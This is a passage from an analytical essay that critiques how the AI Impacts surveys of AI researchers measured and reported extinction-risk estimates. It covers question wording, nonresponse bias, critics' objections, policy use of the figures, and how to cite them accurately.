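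After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed its text. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the old version in a December blog post, writing that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

The institute changed the question so that it could score the forecasts, then reported the answers as if it had asked the original question. This would have been a mistake even if the answers had no flaws.

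### "At least 5%"

AI Impacts states its headline result more cautiously than most journalists do. In its summary of the 2023 survey, the median respondent gives a 5% or more chance to extinction or something similar. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, explained the "or more" in an FAQ published in October 2025. Anyone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years must see at least a 5% chance over all time, and anyone who sees a 5% chance of one kind of catastrophe must see at least that for all kinds together. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, it infers that the group as a whole puts the general risk at 5% or higher.

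The inference is valid if respondents never rate a narrower event as more likely than a broader one, but the loss-of-control answers did not meet that condition. By the same reasoning, their median of 10% implies a median of at least 10% for all kinds of AI catastrophe, yet the median answer to the general question was 5%. In the FAQ, the 10% result counts as another case of "5% or more", which avoids the conflict.

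Whether the inference can be repaired depends on why the loss-of-control answers were higher. If people who read the general question overlooked some dangers, "at least 5%" is true but too low. If the loss-of-control wording inflated the answers, then answers to narrow questions can be too high, and a narrow answer can serve as a minimum for the broad question only after someone shows that its wording didn't inflate it.

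The hundred-year question is probably safer to cite than the loss-of-control question, because it only adds a deadline to the general question. Citing it also adds little, since the general question produced a median of 5% without the deadline.

AI Impacts tried four wordings of its extinction question in 2023, and at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more to each. This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from one loaded question. AI Impacts also calculated that the true medians would still be 5% if the least worried 5% had quit the survey in annoyance and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

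The smallest of the four medians is a minimum only for those wordings, and another wording could produce a lower one. The 2019 survey by another team, which used a looser definition of human-level AI, had a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. All four 2023 wordings also asked for percentages, and nobody has given AI researchers the "1 in X" format that drastically lowered the public's median. It is therefore accurate to say that the lowest median among the four wordings was 5%, but not that researchers put the risk at no less than 5%.

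The phrase is also easy to misread as meaning that the risk itself is at least 5%. Even a correct lower bound on researchers' estimates would not be a lower bound on the risk.

### Objections to the survey

Some researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey objected to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. He also complained that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion.

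The assumption does not seem to have raised the numbers, since the five-outcome question included it and had a lower mean than the general question, which left it out. His broader complaint, that the survey puts extinction into people's heads, is harder to dismiss, because earlier questions can change later answers a great deal. AI Impacts could check this with data it already has, because a random half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction first came up, and the other half did not. If the order matters, the two halves should give different answers to the extinction questions.

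Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. More detail might not have lowered the numbers, since the question that named a cause had the highest median and mean. But he is right that a bare percentage doesn't show which catastrophe a respondent had in mind. AI Impacts concedes that the public may take the result as a risk of literal extinction when many respondents were thinking of something else.

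Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She noted that AI Impacts had left out the AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Seniority made little difference to the answers, but the broader concern about who replies is serious, because 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not reply.

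On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, and 42% gave it less. If researchers in the first group had been 1.4 times as likely to reply as those in the second, everyone invited would have split about evenly. If the difference had been any larger, the median among all the invited researchers would be below 5%.

AI Impacts has some evidence against a difference as large as 1.4-fold. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, but they made up only a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and tended to give higher estimates of the risk. These checks make a difference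 that large seem unlikely but can't exclude it, so a careful writer would say "researchers who answered" and not "AI researchers".

### Whether policy should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic exercise but object to using it to justify laws. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them an explanation. "The experts said 5%" is not an explanation unless the experts can say where the 5% came from. The objection is stronger for a survey median, because AI Impacts does not ask respondents to defend their numbers.

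They also doubt that combining many guesses helps, since the guessers may share the same biases. Researchers often enter AI because they believe it will change the world, and that belief makes it easier to imagine that the change could be terrible.

A track record can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, telling the two apart from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would probably be enough if they answered the same questions. But nobody has a record that long, so a good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence about whether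 a person's 1% should have been one in a million.

In September 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hinton partly agreed with this criticism, since he introduced his 10% estimate by saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

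Khlaaf's standard still allows some uses of a survey. Unlike a forecast of extinction, which cannot be checked in time, the claim that 47% of 1,321 people answered 10% or more can be checked by anyone, and another team could repeat the survey to see if the result is similar.

Grace's main reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful AI is acting on a guess that the danger is small enough, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Molly Hickman of Metaculus writes in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can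 be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either.

These replies show that officials have to act on some view of the risk, but not that this view should be a survey median. An official could also look for policies that make sense across the full, wide range of estimates, an approach Englander was happy to accept.

How much the wording matters depends on the decision. Suppose officials would fund research on controlling AI if they thought the risk was above 1%, and would ban a technology only if they thought it was above 30%. They would do the same at 5% as at 10%, so it would not matter which question AI Impacts asked. If they instead had a rule to act at 7%, the policy would depend on whether the survey asked about "future AI advances" or "human inability to control" AI. If respondents' true belief behind the 5% were closer to one in a million, the survey would not justify even funding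 the research.

### The claim that nobody in the field is worried

Grace's other reply is stronger. People used to say that no one who worked on AI worried about extinction, and the public could reasonably find that reassuring. The survey refutes that claim even if its numbers are inaccurate.

It would take much more selective replying to undermine the refutation than to shift the median. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Even if researchers with answers that high had been three times as likely to reply as the others, about 23% of everyone invited would still have answered 10% or more.

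Many researchers also express concern about AI risk when they answer in words. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 41% called this a very important problem and 13% put it among the most important in the field. In a 2022 survey of 327 natural language processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Neither question asked for a probability, so a habit of answering 5% can't explain these results.

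These results are easy to overstate. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Most did not think that working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, found it contradictory that so many researchers gave extinction a 10% chance and so few expressed extreme concern about it. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 43% had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, while 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. These answers don't strictly conflict, because the concern question covered only the next thirty years. Still, some respondents who typed 10% may have meant something milder than a literal 10% chance.

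The median also doesn't measure what researchers want done. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. An advocate reporting support for a slowdown should cite that question.

### Why the same words have to come back

Nobody knows how much the wording adds to or takes from the answers in any one year, but the problem mostly disappears when comparing years. If the average answer is the average belief plus some fixed wording effect *W*, then

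change in answers = (belief in 2024 + *W*) − (belief in 2023 + *W*) = change in belief.

When surveys ask the same question in the same words, the effect of the wording, *W*, cancels out of comparisons between their medians, whatever its size. This is why AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same since 2016, and why the 2019 survey's 2% doesn't belong on the same trend line as the 5% results before and after it.

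Wording effects no longer cancel out if the same words start to affect people differently. "Future AI advances" probably brought different things to mind in the summer of 2022 than in late 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A change in the answers may therefore reflect a change in belief or a change in what the question suggests, and we can't tell which from identical wording.

Sometimes researchers have to update a question. AI Impacts handled this well in 2023, when it wanted to add an example about bias to its question on AI safety research. It gave half of the respondents the old list of examples and the other half the new one. The answers did not differ, so it combined them and continued the series. If they had differed, it could have used the gap to estimate how much to adjust the older results.

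Even with identical wording, the median is a poor way to follow a trend because it jumps between round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, but the median stayed at 5%. The following year, a much smaller rise in the share who answered 10% or more to the general question doubled that question's median.

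The median could have doubled from 5% to 10% by chance alone. Suppose the true share of respondents answering 10% or more was 48.5% in both years, and half of the 2024 respondents, about 745 people, got the general question, as in 2023. Ignoring the few answers between 5% and 10%, random variation would then give a median of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 nearly one time in five.

The share of respondents above a fixed threshold is a steadier measure than the median. The pooled share who gave a probability of 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, and a rise that large would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. So the answers probably did rise, unless the lower response rate in 2024 brought in a different mix of people.

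### A model citation

A full citation of the 2023 result needs the wording, the population, the date, the number of people who answered and the spread:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those it contacted replied. It asked 1,321 respondents how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. When it asked 661 others how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, the median was 10%.

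For 2024, Portfolio gives the number of people who answered the three versions together, so the pooled figures are the ones to lead with:

In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated the survey with researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,489 of them answered one of three similar questions about extinction or comparable disempowerment. Among those 1,489, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, up from 47% in 2023. 26% gave at least 25%, and about a quarter gave 1% or less. For the most general question, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

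A journalist with room for one sentence could write that about half of the 1,489 AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. That sentence leaves out the spread of answers and the exact wording of the question, but it is true and doesn't present the median as a joint forecast.

How much further a writer may go depends on which reading of the answers is right.

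| Claim | If there is no belief behind the answers | If beliefs are real but imprecise | If the answers reflect real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more to this question in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many AI researchers take the risk seriously | Not on the strength of the percentages | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers disagree widely about the risk | No, the scatter may be noise | Only for gaps too wide for one person's range, such as 1% against 50% | Yes |
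| Respondents were slightly more worried in 2024 than in 2023 | No, publicity may have moved the answers | Yes, judging by the shares and not the median | Yes, judging by the shares and not the median |
| The typical respondent believes the risk is 5% | No | No, only that it is low but not negligible | Only with the wording attached |
| There is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction | No | No | No |

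The last claim fails in every column because it is about the world, while all three readings are about respondents. It is weakest if the disagreement is real. AI Impacts acknowledges that if researchers sincerely believe everything from 0% to 70%, most of them must be far from whatever figure the evidence supports. It adds that the group's combined judgment might still be good, but nobody has found a way to check.
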